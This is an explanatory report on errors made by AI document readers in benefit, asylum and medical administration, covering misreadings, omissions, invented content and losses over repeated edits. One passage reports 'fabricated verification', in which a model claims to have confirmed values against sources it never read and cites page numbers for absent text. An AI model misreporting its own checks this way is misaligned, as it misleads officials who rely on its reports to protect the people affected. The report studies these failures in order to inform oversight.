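# Human oversight of AI document-processing errors in safety-critical administration

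## How document readers are used in administration, and what counts as an error

Public bodies and hospitals receive very large numbers of benefit claims, asylum files, referral letters, test forms and cargo papers. For most of the history of this work, clerks read the documents and typed the contents into a database. Some offices now use a document reader for the first reading, usually because of the volume. A document reader is a system built on a language model (software that generates text by predicting what comes next) that turns a document into field values, a summary or a category, which staff then act on. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese programme that reimburses energy-saving home improvements. The programme received about 80,000 claims with eleven documents each on average, and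 reviewers had to fill in a checklist of more than 80 items per claim. A document reader went through all the claims in less than three weeks.

### From scan to decision

When an office receives a paper application with a doctor's letter attached, it scans the pages into images, which a computer can store but not search. Text recognition, known technically as optical character recognition (OCR), turns the images into characters. Extraction then picks out the values the office needs, such as a date of birth or an invoice total, and puts each into a field. For a long document, the office may want a summary instead. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), defines OCR as reproducing only what is visible on the page and treats interpreting that content as a later task.

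Many current systems combine the steps. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for scanned memory tests and questionnaires on attention disorders. The system first uses a model to assign each page to a form type, then extracts the scores directly from the image with a prompt written for that type. This design is quick to build and easy to extend, but it leaves no full transcript that a person could compare with the page.

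After extracting the values, the software sorts the files. In the Portuguese programme, it compared each extracted value with the one the applicant had typed in, and labelled a match "No Verification Needed" and a mismatch "Manual Check". Roughly a tenth of the documents came in file types the system could not process, and those went to reviewers with a notice. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sorts disability claims by the medical evidence that its software finds. According to a guide from PsychArmor (2022), a training organisation, a claim with enough evidence goes to a rating official as ready for decision. For other claims, the system orders a medical examination or drafts the request for one. Sorting therefore determines how much human attention a file gets, using values that nobody has yet checked.

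In most designs, an official then reviews the file and decides. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, has a tool that summarises asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the tool as an aid to decision-makers, and a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) states that they must still read all the evidence. Other designs automate the decision as well. For some survivors' death benefits, the automated process at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) creates the rating decision, the award and the letter, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026).

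### Classifying characters and generating text

OCR machines of the 1950s matched each printed shape against stored templates. Later software learned the shapes from examples, but many systems still worked in much the same way. They located a line of text, cut it into small pieces, and gave each piece the character whose shape fit best. Such programs use little information about words, so when they fail they tend to put a wrong letter into a word, which often looks misspelled as a result.

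A vision-language model works differently. One component converts the image into a series of numerical codes, a second translates these into the form that a language model accepts, and the language model then writes out the text piece by piece. At each step it draws on a probability of the form

P(next piece of text | image, text written so far).

The model's output depends on both the image and the text already written. A sharp image largely determines the output, but when the scan is faint or small, the text has more influence, and the model completes the line with whatever usually follows.

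Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, measured this by removing the second source of information. They ran a range of systems on pages of ordinary English and pages of random letters in word-length groups. At its highest image compression, DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model, fell by 68 percentage points, from 88% precision on the English to about 20% on the random letters. Other models that generate text directly from the image lost roughly 40 to 60 points. PaddleOCR-v5, which recognises characters in a separate stage, lost about 5 and still reached 89.5%. This older architecture does not guarantee accuracy, though. MinerU, also built in stages, scored under 10% because it treated the whole page as a single block of text.

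Real forms aren't pages of random letters, so these figures are a poor guide to average performance on them. The figures are more relevant to fields such as surnames, reference numbers and drug doses, which are hard to predict from context and so closer to the random text than to the English. Image quality also matters. In tests reported in *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), three models lost between 38 and 57 points on scrambled text when the image shrank from 1,288 to 448 pixels, and their advantage on meaningful text grew.

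Offices have good reason to accept this weakness. On the handwritten memory tests, Hsu and colleagues got 88% of scores right with a vision-language model and 28% when they used a traditional OCR program to extract the text for a text-only model.

### Which paperwork is safety-critical

Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure could directly cause death, serious injury or comparable harm; *Safety Critical*, a reference page from the engineering body IEEE, gives a similar definition. This report also applies the term to administration in which paperwork could lead indirectly to injury, wrongful detention or removal, untreated illness or the use of force. An official might notice a wrong field on an application form before it leads to harm, and how often this happens needs to be measured.

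US federal policy classifies AI uses by the role their output plays in decisions. A 2025 White House memorandum, quoted in Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effect, in areas that include health and safety. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) considers an output generally not high-impact when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, but adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. On this reading, the same summary tool can be high-impact in one office and not in another, depending on whether officials review the documents behind the summary.

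### Five errors on one form

In a hypothetical application for home nursing after a hospital stay, the applicant has written down an insulin dose of 16 units and a penicillin allergy, left the emergency contact blank and ticked "urgent". The attached doctor's letter also gives 16 units.

| Error | On the page | In the output |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution: a plausible value in place of the real one | Insulin, 16 units | Insulin, 10 units |
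| Omission: content that the output leaves out | Allergic to penicillin | Nothing about allergies |
| Invented content: a value with no basis in the document | Emergency contact blank | A name and telephone number |
| Wrong category: the document or case in the wrong class | "Urgent" ticked | Routine application |
| Fabricated verification: a report of a check that did not happen | Doctor's letter attached | "Dose confirmed against doctor's letter", though the system never opened the letter |

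The wrong dose resembles a real error that Hsu and colleagues illustrate, in which a handwritten total of 16 was read as 10. Of the 260 errors their best model made on the memory tests, 90 were misread numbers and 36 were numbers that the page did not contain. On the attention questionnaires, 23 of the model's 497 errors were scores taken from a neighbouring row. Such substitutions are awkward because the value does appear on the page.

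Researchers do not all classify errors the same way. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026), a study of Uruguayan archives, counts an "e" misread as a "c" in a degraded image as an ordinary recognition error, and reserves "hallucination" for plausible text that the image contradicts or does not support. This distinction helps in working out causes. For an office, it is more useful to distinguish errors by whether the result looks right, because staff have a reason to recheck a garbled word but not a believable dose. A silent error is a wrong output with no warning, low score or visible oddity to prompt a check, and any of the five errors in the table can be silent.

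Putting a document in the wrong category does more damage than misreading a single value. When their system misclassified a page, Hsu and colleagues scored the whole page as zero, whatever the later steps produced. In an office, the wrong category can also send an urgent case to a slow queue, even if every field is correct.

Fabricated verification is the hardest of the five to establish from outside. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted wrong publication dates for ten sources and asked a model to review the data. It reported nine of the ten as correct, which alone could mean that it checked them badly. But for some other planted errors, the model also cited page numbers for text that was not in the source, which is hard to explain if it had read those pages.

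### What the output shows and what it leaves out

Substitutions, invented content, wrong categories and false reports of checks are errors of commission, meaning that the output contains something wrong. A reviewer can look for them by checking each statement against the source. An omission leaves no statement to check, so to find the missing allergy, the reviewer has to read the application itself and ask whether each item should have been in the output. That is most of the work the document reader was supposed to save.

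Omissions are easier to notice when a form has fixed fields. If the model misses an entry in the allergies box, the database shows an empty field and somebody can ask why, whereas a free-text summary shows no gap. Even so, an empty field can mean either that the respondent left the question blank or that the model missed the answer. In Hsu and colleagues' study, the model returned nothing for a question that the respondent had answered "mild" on a page scanned upside down.

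Omissions are common where researchers have looked for them. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which checked data extracted from hospital discharge summaries, recorded 231 omissions and 157 incorrect attributes, its two largest groups of errors. Omissions are also difficult to confirm, so a low count is weak evidence that few occurred. *One note in three* (2026) audited three AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes from consultations, by collecting suspected errors and then trying to refute each one. About 25% of the suspected fabrications survived this check, but only 6% of the suspected omissions did. Some of the suspected omissions were surely not errors, since clinical notes repeat information and a fact missing in one place may appear in another. The paper attributes the difference between its omission share and those of earlier audits at least as much to how errors were measured as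 to the scribes.

### Repeated and scattered errors

A clerk who transposes two digits in one file may get the next one right, and other clerks make different mistakes, but a document reader applies the same model and instructions to every file. A weakness that one kind of page exposes will therefore tend to show up whenever that kind of page arrives. Li and colleagues describe an example from olmOCR 2, a model for reading documents. A programming fault had left blank pages out of its training data, and the model then produced text for blank pages. Benchmark scores did not reveal the fault, since they were the same before and after the developers repaired it.

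People also repeat errors when they share a bad instruction. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found inaccurate decisions in 16 of 60 blood pressure claims and traced them mainly to guidance for the human raters that departed from the department's manual. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a comparison on ultrasound reports, a common error of the human extractor was to read a three-dimensional measurement correctly but fail to split it across the three fields the database required. Errors repeat when they have a shared cause, which is more common with software because a single model may process every file in the country.

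### The running example

Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications of 20 fields each, and its document reader misreads 1% of the 200,000 fields. Field accuracy is 99% however the 2,000 errors are distributed, but the number of people affected varies. If the errors are independent, about 1,820 applications contain at least one. If they all come from one badly designed box, that box is wrong for 2,000 people, a fifth of all applicants. If they come from misclassified forms with every field lost, 100 people have a wholly wrong record and the other 9,900 records are correct.

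The 1% error rate in the example is an assumption, and a fairly optimistic one for handwriting. Hsu and colleagues' best overall error rates, achieved with a small commercial model, were 12% on the memory tests and 2.5% on the questionnaires. The rate also depends on what the office counts as an error, and the example counts only wrong values. In the Portuguese test of about 7,000 fields, 88% of outputs were accurate, but most of the rest were misspellings, wrong capitals or false alerts that a reviewer could spot at once.

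The number of errors left after all the checks is

N × p × (1 − a) × (1 − r × c).

N is the number of fields and p is the misreading rate, so N × p gives the 2,000 misread fields. Automated checks stop a fraction a of these errors, leaving a fraction 1 − a. The office sends a fraction r of the remaining errors to a reviewer, who finds a fraction c of those. Review therefore removes a fraction r × c of the errors that automated checks miss.

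Each share refers to the errors that reach that step. An office that sends a tenth of its fields to reviewers has an r of 0.1 only if it picks them at random. A good selection method raises r, but r can be lower than a tenth if the misread values look more ordinary than the correct ones. Similarly, c should be measured on the errors that reviewers face, which may be harder to catch than average once automated checks have removed the obvious ones.

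The formula assumes that the office corrects every error it finds and that reviewers introduce none of their own. It also gives a wrong telephone number the same weight as a wrong insulin dose. It works for forms, where N is known, but it misses an allergy omitted from a free-text summary, because the omission is not among the 200,000 fields counted.

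## Misreading: plausible text in place of what the page says

The applicant wrote 16 units of insulin on the application for home nursing, but the document reader returned 10. A clerk who could not read the second digit would probably have left a question mark or phoned the doctor. A vision-language model usually produces a number anyway, because it has to produce some text at every step and tends to produce text that fits the sentence.

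### How a blurred 6 becomes a 0

Suppose that a fold in the paper has blurred the second digit. The marks look more like a 6 than a 0, but not clearly so. The text already written is "Insulin, 1", and in the documents that the model learned from, a dose of 10 units is more common than a dose of 16. Bayes' rule gives an idealised account of how the two kinds of evidence combine:

P(10 | image, text) / P(16 | image, text) = [P(image | 10) / P(image | 16)] × [P(10 | text) / P(16 | text)].

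The image ratio compares how well the marks fit each number, and the text ratio compares how common each number is after those words. If the marks favour 16 by three to one and the wording favours 10 by five to one, the odds are 1/3 × 5, or five to three in favour of 10. With no other candidates, 10 has a probability of 62.5%. Transcription software usually takes the likeliest candidate, so it writes 10 every time. The text doesn't show the 37.5% chance of 16, though a confidence score may partly indicate it. On a clean scan, the marks might favour 16 by a thousand to one, and the wording would not change the result.

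A real model does not calculate the two ratios separately, and training can make it rely too heavily on either. Still, the formula explains why a better image helps. DeepSeek-OCR got about 20% of random text right at its highest compression, but 62% when Liang and colleagues compressed the image less. Training also matters. Li and colleagues report that MonkeyOCRv2's accuracy on small images of scrambled text rose from 55% to 72% when its image component was also trained to reproduce the pixels of the page.

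One misreading can make another more likely. The 10 becomes part of the text the model works from, so if the model reads the doctor's letter in the same pass, it is now more likely to misread a faint 16 there as 10. The two outputs would then agree, and a reviewer who compared only the outputs would find nothing wrong.

### Legible words that models change

Models also change text that anybody could read. Liang and colleagues printed a sentence with "Speaker" changed to "Squeaker", and DeepSeek-OCR transcribed the word as "Square". It also turned "ayreadl" into "already".

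Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured this behaviour in 15 systems. They took 1,455 passages of English, Chinese and Korean web text, altered about 5% of the characters, and rendered each passage as a crisp one-page document. The altered words were plainly visible, so the correct response was to copy them. GPT-5.4-mini made errors on about 3% of the scrambled English words, and in 24% of those errors it restored the original word. olmOCR-2, a model built for reading documents, restored the original in 59% of its errors. Two traditional OCR programs never restored a word, and neither did Gemini-3-Flash, so a language model can copy odd text faithfully.

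The altered words also made some models worse at reading the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%. An office that compared Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini-3-Flash on clean pages would have seen no difference between them, since both had an error rate of 0.35%. On the unaltered words of scrambled pages, Qwen3.5-4B's error rate rose to 2.18% and Gemini-3-Flash's to only 0.41%.

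To find out why models restore words, Lee and colleagues examined the internal workings of Qwen3-VL-4B. In some layers, the model gave the parts of the image with scrambled words about twice the weight it gave to normal words, so it had not overlooked them. It restored a word almost only when its internal representation of the scrambled version stayed close to that of the correct one, which is more common with short words. It restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words of four to six letters and none of eight or more. Other models may behave differently.

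A preference for likely text does not explain every plausible error. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models and two traditional programs on Ancient Greek and Arabic print. When they altered characters, the share of wrong characters rose by at least 10 percentage points in every vision-language model and by at most about 6 in the traditional programs. They then compared how probable each output was with and without the image. In the Greek tests, olmOCR-2's substituted words stayed fairly probable without the image, which is consistent with a preference for likely text. Qwen3-VL-8B's substituted words depended on the image more than its ordinary letter confusions did, so they probably began as visual mistakes.

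Because the causes differ, no single remedy works everywhere. One technique that gives the image more influence during generation improved both Qwen models in Greek but made both worse in Arabic. Instructions help somewhat. When Lee and colleagues told two small models to copy everything exactly and correct nothing, the errors added by the alterations fell by roughly 30% to 50%. With the same instruction, however, one model's word error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

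### Names, dates, doses and reference numbers

After "the patient was admitted to", the word "hospital" is easy to predict, so a model that relies on the surrounding words will usually be right. Those words give little help with a surname, which could be any of many thousands, and they tend to suggest common ones. A rare surname that resembles a common one is therefore at particular risk of being misread. For doses and dates, the surrounding words suggest the usual value, but forms include a box for the dose because a patient's dose may differ from the usual one.

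Models misread reference numbers in another way, because no familiar word is close enough to replace them. In Lee and colleagues' single-word tests, Qwen3-VL-4B never restored a word whose letters they had replaced at random, but it sometimes returned a prominent word from elsewhere on the page. When they altered the highlighted word "coverage" in an article about automated telephone calls, the model answered "robocalls".

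The same paper reports a test on 150 real product-compliance documents containing ten-character product codes. Systems were scored by F1, which falls when a system misses a code or returns a wrong one. Five small models that read the page images directly had a median score of 69%, with a range of 35% to 94%. Systems that first transcribed the page and then passed the text to a language model had a median of 93.5%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of separate transcription, because the second group used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than the five small ones. Still, the lowest-scoring small model would be no use for matching files to people.

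Numbers can also lose digits. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen the language ability of a small vision-language model. The modified model shortened 5.04 to 5 and 25.9 to 25, and when asked for the date on a receipt, it gave the shop's opening hours. It also read a handwritten "soul" as "saul" and "beer" as "6er", although "6er" is no more plausible as English than "beer". These examples come from cases that an unmodified version had answered correctly, so they show kinds of error but not how common they are.

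### The Xerox scanners of 2013

Machines were replacing digits unnoticed before offices had language models. In August 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, reported that Xerox WorkCentre machines were changing numbers in the documents they scanned. On one building plan, three rooms of 14.13, 17.42 and 21.11 square metres all came out as 14.13. The fault came from image compression, not text recognition. To make files smaller, the machines stored one copy of small image patches that looked alike and used it in place of the others. When they matched patches showing different numbers, a crisp copy of the wrong number appeared on the page. Xerox at first linked the fault to a lower-quality setting, then confirmed that it could occur at other settings and issued a software update.

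The compression method took its replacements from elsewhere on the same page, without regard to which numbers were likely. The result was still much the same for the person checking, because a wrong number looked as sharp as a right one. It was worse in one respect, because a reviewer can catch a wrong dose from an AI document reader by looking at the scan, whereas here the scan itself was wrong. An office that had thrown away the paper had nothing correct to compare it with.

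### Character and word error rates

Researchers usually measure transcription by counting the edits that would turn the output into the correct text. The character error rate (CER) is

CER = (wrong characters + missing characters + added characters) / characters in the correct text.

The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with words. Both rates can exceed 100%, because a model that repeats itself may add more text than the page contains.

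Character error rate (CER) does not measure how harmful an error is. On a page of 1,000 characters, reading "16 units" as "10 units" puts the wrong dose in the patient's record, but the CER is only 0.1% because one character is wrong. If the model instead gets every digit right but writes "3 March 2026" as "03/03/2026", the harmless change of format takes eight edits and the CER is 0.8%.

A low CER can also mean many wrong fields. If each character has the same independent chance e of being wrong, a field of L characters contains at least one error with probability

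1 − (1 − e)^L.

With a CER of 1%, almost 10% of ten-character reference numbers would be wrong. The CER would have to be about 0.1% for fields of that length to match the running example's 1% misreading rate. Real errors cluster, so the formula is only a rough guide, but an office that buys a system with "99% character accuracy" should not expect 99% of its fields to be right.

### The Uruguayan archive

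Gardella and colleagues tested how well these measures reflect the errors that matter to people who use the documents. They used documents from the Berrutti archive, which holds more than three million microfilmed pages, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most are typewritten reports by government agencies, often with handwritten notes. Investigators use such archives to identify victims and reconstruct state violence, so a changed name can affect a human rights case. The test set had 175 page images in pure black and white, many with heavy noise and overlapping marks.

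The researchers compared 17 systems: four traditional OCR programs, ten vision-language models made for documents, and three general ones. They instructed the systems that accepted free-form instructions to preserve spelling, abbreviations, dates and numbers, not to correct or invent anything, and to mark unreadable text as illegible. They ran one general model, Qwen 3.6, with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

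| System | Kind | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | General model | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Surya-OCR | Document model | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| DocTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional | 8.18% | 10.87% | 22.42% | 27.33% |

The paper concludes that vision-language models consistently outperform traditional programs. This is true of the best models by median, but less clear by mean. DocTR and PP-OCRv5 both had a lower mean character error rate (CER) than Qwen 3.6 with reasoning. But these two programs got far more words wrong, probably because their errors were single letters scattered over many words, and such errors are easier to notice.

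Qwen's median CER was 1.72% but its mean was 11.17%, which shows that its errors were concentrated on a minority of pages. If the failed pages had a CER of 100% and the rest averaged 2%, about 9% of the pages, or 16 of the 175, would have to fail to produce that mean. The paper does not give the actual split. An official who tries the system on a handful of pages may well see only good ones and conclude that it hardly needs checking.

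The failed pages are in some ways the lesser problem, since a page with half its text missing is fairly easy to detect. Gardella and colleagues found four recurring types of failure, and some of them leave a page that reads perfectly well:

- **Incomplete transcription.** Models left out passages at the beginning, middle or end of a page. Others stopped transcribing and repeated the same text over and over, often after a long row of dots.
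- **Spelling correction.** Qwen 3.6 with reasoning corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" (for *permanentes*) as it was. Even a correction can involve a guess: "avejas" is one letter away from both *abejas*, bees, and *ovejas*, sheep.
- **Invented additions.** In an area with no recoverable text, most of the models shown wrote plausible words and did not mark it as illegible. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words did not come from the image. Some models also added names to clearly legible lists of people.
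- **Changes of meaning.** Models replaced one person's name with another's and one country with another, usually where the page was clearly legible. The sentence stayed grammatical and the CER barely moved.

Added and swapped names are the most serious of these errors for an office that acts on the text, because they can attach a record to the wrong person. They occurred even though the prompt forbade them.

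The study's error rates do not apply to ordinary forms, because black-and-white microfilm is harder to read than most paper that arrives at an office today. For privacy reasons, the researchers used only models that run locally, which excludes commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They give examples of the four types but do not count them, so the study shows that models swap names on legible pages but not how often.

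### Accuracy on page reading in 2026

Newer systems do very well on clean print. The table gives the most relevant recent results. The scores from OmniDocBench, a public test of full-page transcription, are out of 100, and higher is better. Its score for tables compares the layout and the contents of the cells.

| Material | System | Result | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean printed English | Gemini-3-Flash | WER 0.34% | Lee and colleagues, July 2026 |
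| Clean printed English | GPT-5.4-mini | WER 0.40% | Lee and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Clean printed Korean | Gemini-3-Flash | WER 4.85% | Lee and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Clean printed Korean | GPT-5.4-mini | WER 8.23% | Lee and colleagues, July 2026 |
| OmniDocBench, text | Eight document-reading systems | 95.60 to 97.35 | Li and colleagues, as of October 2026 |
| OmniDocBench, tables | The same eight | 88.04 to 96.82 | Li and colleagues, as of October 2026 |

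The eight systems are within two points of one another on ordinary text but almost nine points apart on tables. This matters because many forms are laid out as tables, and a value in the wrong row is as plausible as one in the right row. Size is a poor guide to quality, since every one of the eight that scored above 95 overall has at most 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the larger ones scored 94 or less. General-purpose models on the official leaderboard scored from 83.76 to 93.70.

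Many applicants now send photographs, and generative models have an advantage in reading them. Li and colleagues report a test on the same 1,355 pages captured under five conditions. PP-StructureV3, a traditional toolkit, fell from 84.68 on flat scans to 37.98 on skewed pages, while every generative system stayed above 85 under all five conditions. An office that went back to traditional OCR to avoid substitutions could therefore end up with more errors overall. Another test, covering 17 languages, found larger errors on photographs and non-Latin scripts, particularly among open-source models.

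There is much less evidence on ordinary government forms. None of the eight systems in the table is a general commercial model such as GPT-6, Claude or Gemini, and the three commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested on clean print are smaller, cheaper versions. The results closest to office work are still those of Hsu and colleagues from 2026, whose best error rates were all above the 1% used in the running example. A 1% rate is more plausible for clean print in a well-supported language. But even on clean print, Gemini-3-Flash's word error rate was about 14 times as high in Korean as in English, so an office needs to measure p separately for each kind of document it receives.

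## Omissions and altered content in summaries and repeated edits

When a model transcribes a page, any missing line is an error. A summary has to leave out most of the file, so a missing fact is an error only if the reader needed it. Offices can also use models to edit documents, for example to merge two records or update a case note. Each rewrite can lose or change something, and the next one starts from that version, including any errors.

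### A true summary that misleads

Suppose the applicant for home nursing encloses this letter from the doctor:

> Mr Adler went home on 3 May after treatment for pneumonia. He takes 16 units of insulin every evening. He injects it himself, but his daughter has to read the dial on the pen for him, and she moves abroad on 20 May. He has had no falls since he left hospital. An X-ray showed a small shadow on one lung. It is probably a scar, but we have not ruled out cancer, and he needs a scan by the end of June.

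A document reader might summarise it like this:

> Mr Adler went home on 3 May after treatment for pneumonia. He injects himself with 16 units of insulin every evening, with his daughter's help. He has had no falls since he left hospital. An X-ray showed a small shadow on one lung, probably a scar.

Every sentence of the summary is true, but it omits that nobody will be at home to read Mr Adler's insulin dose from 20 May and that he needs a scan for possible cancer. An official who read only the summary would probably treat the application as routine, because Mr Adler seems to be recovering and to have help at home. A clerk who only wanted to know the insulin dose could still have used the summary safely.

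*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission as information that a clinician would have put in the summary but that the model's summary does not cover. The definition depends on what a clinician would include because clinicians themselves leave out so much. The researchers compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions with the summaries that clinicians had written. About 64% of the sentences had no bearing on anything in the summary. Roughly 30% supported a statement in the summary but added a detail, such as a value or a time, that the clinician had left out. The other 6% appeared in the summary directly. These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the labels, and it agreed only moderately with clinicians.

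Predicting which sentences matter is also hard. Lin and colleagues ranked sentences by their position in the record and by how often they recurred, but these methods were hardly better than chance at identifying the sentences clinicians had used. Vocabulary was a better guide. This suggests one way a model could omit the daughter's departure. Summaries of medical letters usually contain diagnoses, drugs and test results, so a model that follows the usual pattern would be unlikely to include a relative's travel plans.

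### How often important facts go missing

Clinicians who check AI summaries against the records tend to find more omissions than unsupported statements, but the ratio varies widely. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of 147 chart summaries that found 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements. In another evaluation, 47% of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, an older model, contained an omission and 42% contained an unsupported statement. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. Some of this variation probably arises because reviewers have to decide which facts were important enough to count.

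Clinicians can disagree about which omissions matter. In a test reported in *OmitEHR*, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays, software picked out ten likely omissions from each summary, and two clinicians judged them independently. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 candidates clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71. In 24 of the 25 summaries, there was at least one omission that both considered meaningful. The clinicians saw a short explanation beside each candidate and no decoys, which may have made them too ready to accept the software's suggestions. But nobody read the full records, which average about 580 sentences, to find omissions that the software had missed.

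The audit of AI scribes in *One note in three* confirmed few of its suspected omissions, but Fox and colleagues report that 31% of its 565 notes had at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures was missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication. The share of notes with a failure falls to 25% if invented identity details and dates are excluded, since a real patient record would have supplied that information.

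Notes written by people also omit facts. Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes from a public collection with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was nearly 11. Missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies of all grades. The comparison was stricter than the standard doctors work to, since a concise note can properly leave things out. To find out whether an AI document reader omits more than staff do, an office would have to measure both against the same standard.

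### Merged sources, lost qualifiers and additions

Suppose Mr Adler's file also contains a letter from last year, when he was taking 10 units of insulin. A summary of the file might state that he has taken 10 units every evening since he went home on 3 May. The dose comes from one letter and the date from the other, and no document supports the combination. A reviewer who searches the file for "10 units" will find it in a doctor's letter and may stop checking.

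Shortening a sentence can also remove the words that limit it. Dropping "not" from "we have not ruled out cancer" reverses its meaning. When "probably a scar" becomes "a scar", Fox and colleagues call the change hardened uncertainty. In one of their examples, a doctor told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. A clinician wrote that note, so the error is not unique to models. It is particularly risky in administration, where the official often has no medical training and accepts the certainty as stated.

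Two of the three AI scribes in the audit recorded physical examinations for consultations that had taken place by telephone. They had turned what the patient said about past symptoms into a doctor's findings. Someone assessing a disability claim would usually give an examination finding more weight than the claimant's own account, so this error makes the evidence look stronger than it is, even if the symptoms are real.

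### Unsupported claims with the source at hand

Giving a model the source document reduces its reliance on memory, but the model can still add claims that the document does not support. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, runs a public leaderboard that tracks how often this happens. Models summarise a set of articles that the company keeps private, and a detection program checks each summary for unsupported statements. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the program flags.

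*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the results as of 22 October 2026. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models were not reliably better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four of the newest models.

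These percentages depend on the detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes limitations in such programs and proposes a replacement that uses examples labelled by people. To see how far errors in detection could distort a rate, take two commercial checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested on a different benchmark. Each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a detector with the same error rates judged summaries of which 5% were really unfaithful, it would flag

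0.05 × 0.67 + 0.95 × 0.11 = 13.8%

of them, and about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms. Vectara's detector may be much better than this. Still, the leaderboard is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many summaries in an office will contain an invention. Even the comparison may be unfair to models that paraphrase freely, since a detector has less to object to in a summary that copies its sentences from the article.

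The leaderboard also measures only what models add, so the summary of Mr Adler's letter would get a perfect score. Asking a second model to look for omissions would help little, because Fox and colleagues found that models used this way detect them at a rate close to chance.

### DELEGATE-52: what survives a chain of edits

Loss is easier to measure in editing than in summarising, because an edit should preserve most of the content. In April 2026, Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research published a test called DELEGATE-52 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, genealogy, crystallography and music notation.

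Scoring an edited document normally requires somebody to prepare the correct result. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by having the model make each edit and then reverse it. In one task, the model splits the accounts of a non-profit organisation into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is damage. The test chains ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, each starting from the previous one's output.

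A program written for each domain compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting it as 0.2 kg does not. The researchers also checked that models were not scoring well by leaving documents unchanged. In a sample of about 12,400 steps, a model acting as judge classified 94% as full or partial attempts at the edit.

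The table gives scores for five of the models, where 100 means that all content was preserved. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe loss by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
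| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

By the end, the best three models had lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Results varied greatly by document type. Most models could edit Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' 98% threshold for being ready for such work in only 11 of the 52 domains.

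Better models also cause a different mix of damage, with a smaller share from missing content and a larger share from wrong content. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models, where the rest was content that remained in the document but was wrong. A person might notice that a ledger has become much shorter, but a ledger with the right number of entries and some wrong amounts looks normal. As the average score improves, a higher proportion of the errors can therefore be hard to notice.

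### Document length, distractor files and tools

Three further experiments tested conditions common in offices. The table gives the results for GPT 5.4. A token is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words.

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without distractor files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
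| Documents of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Documents of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

Length had the largest effect. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered scores by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. This experiment used only five domains and no distractor files, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the main test.

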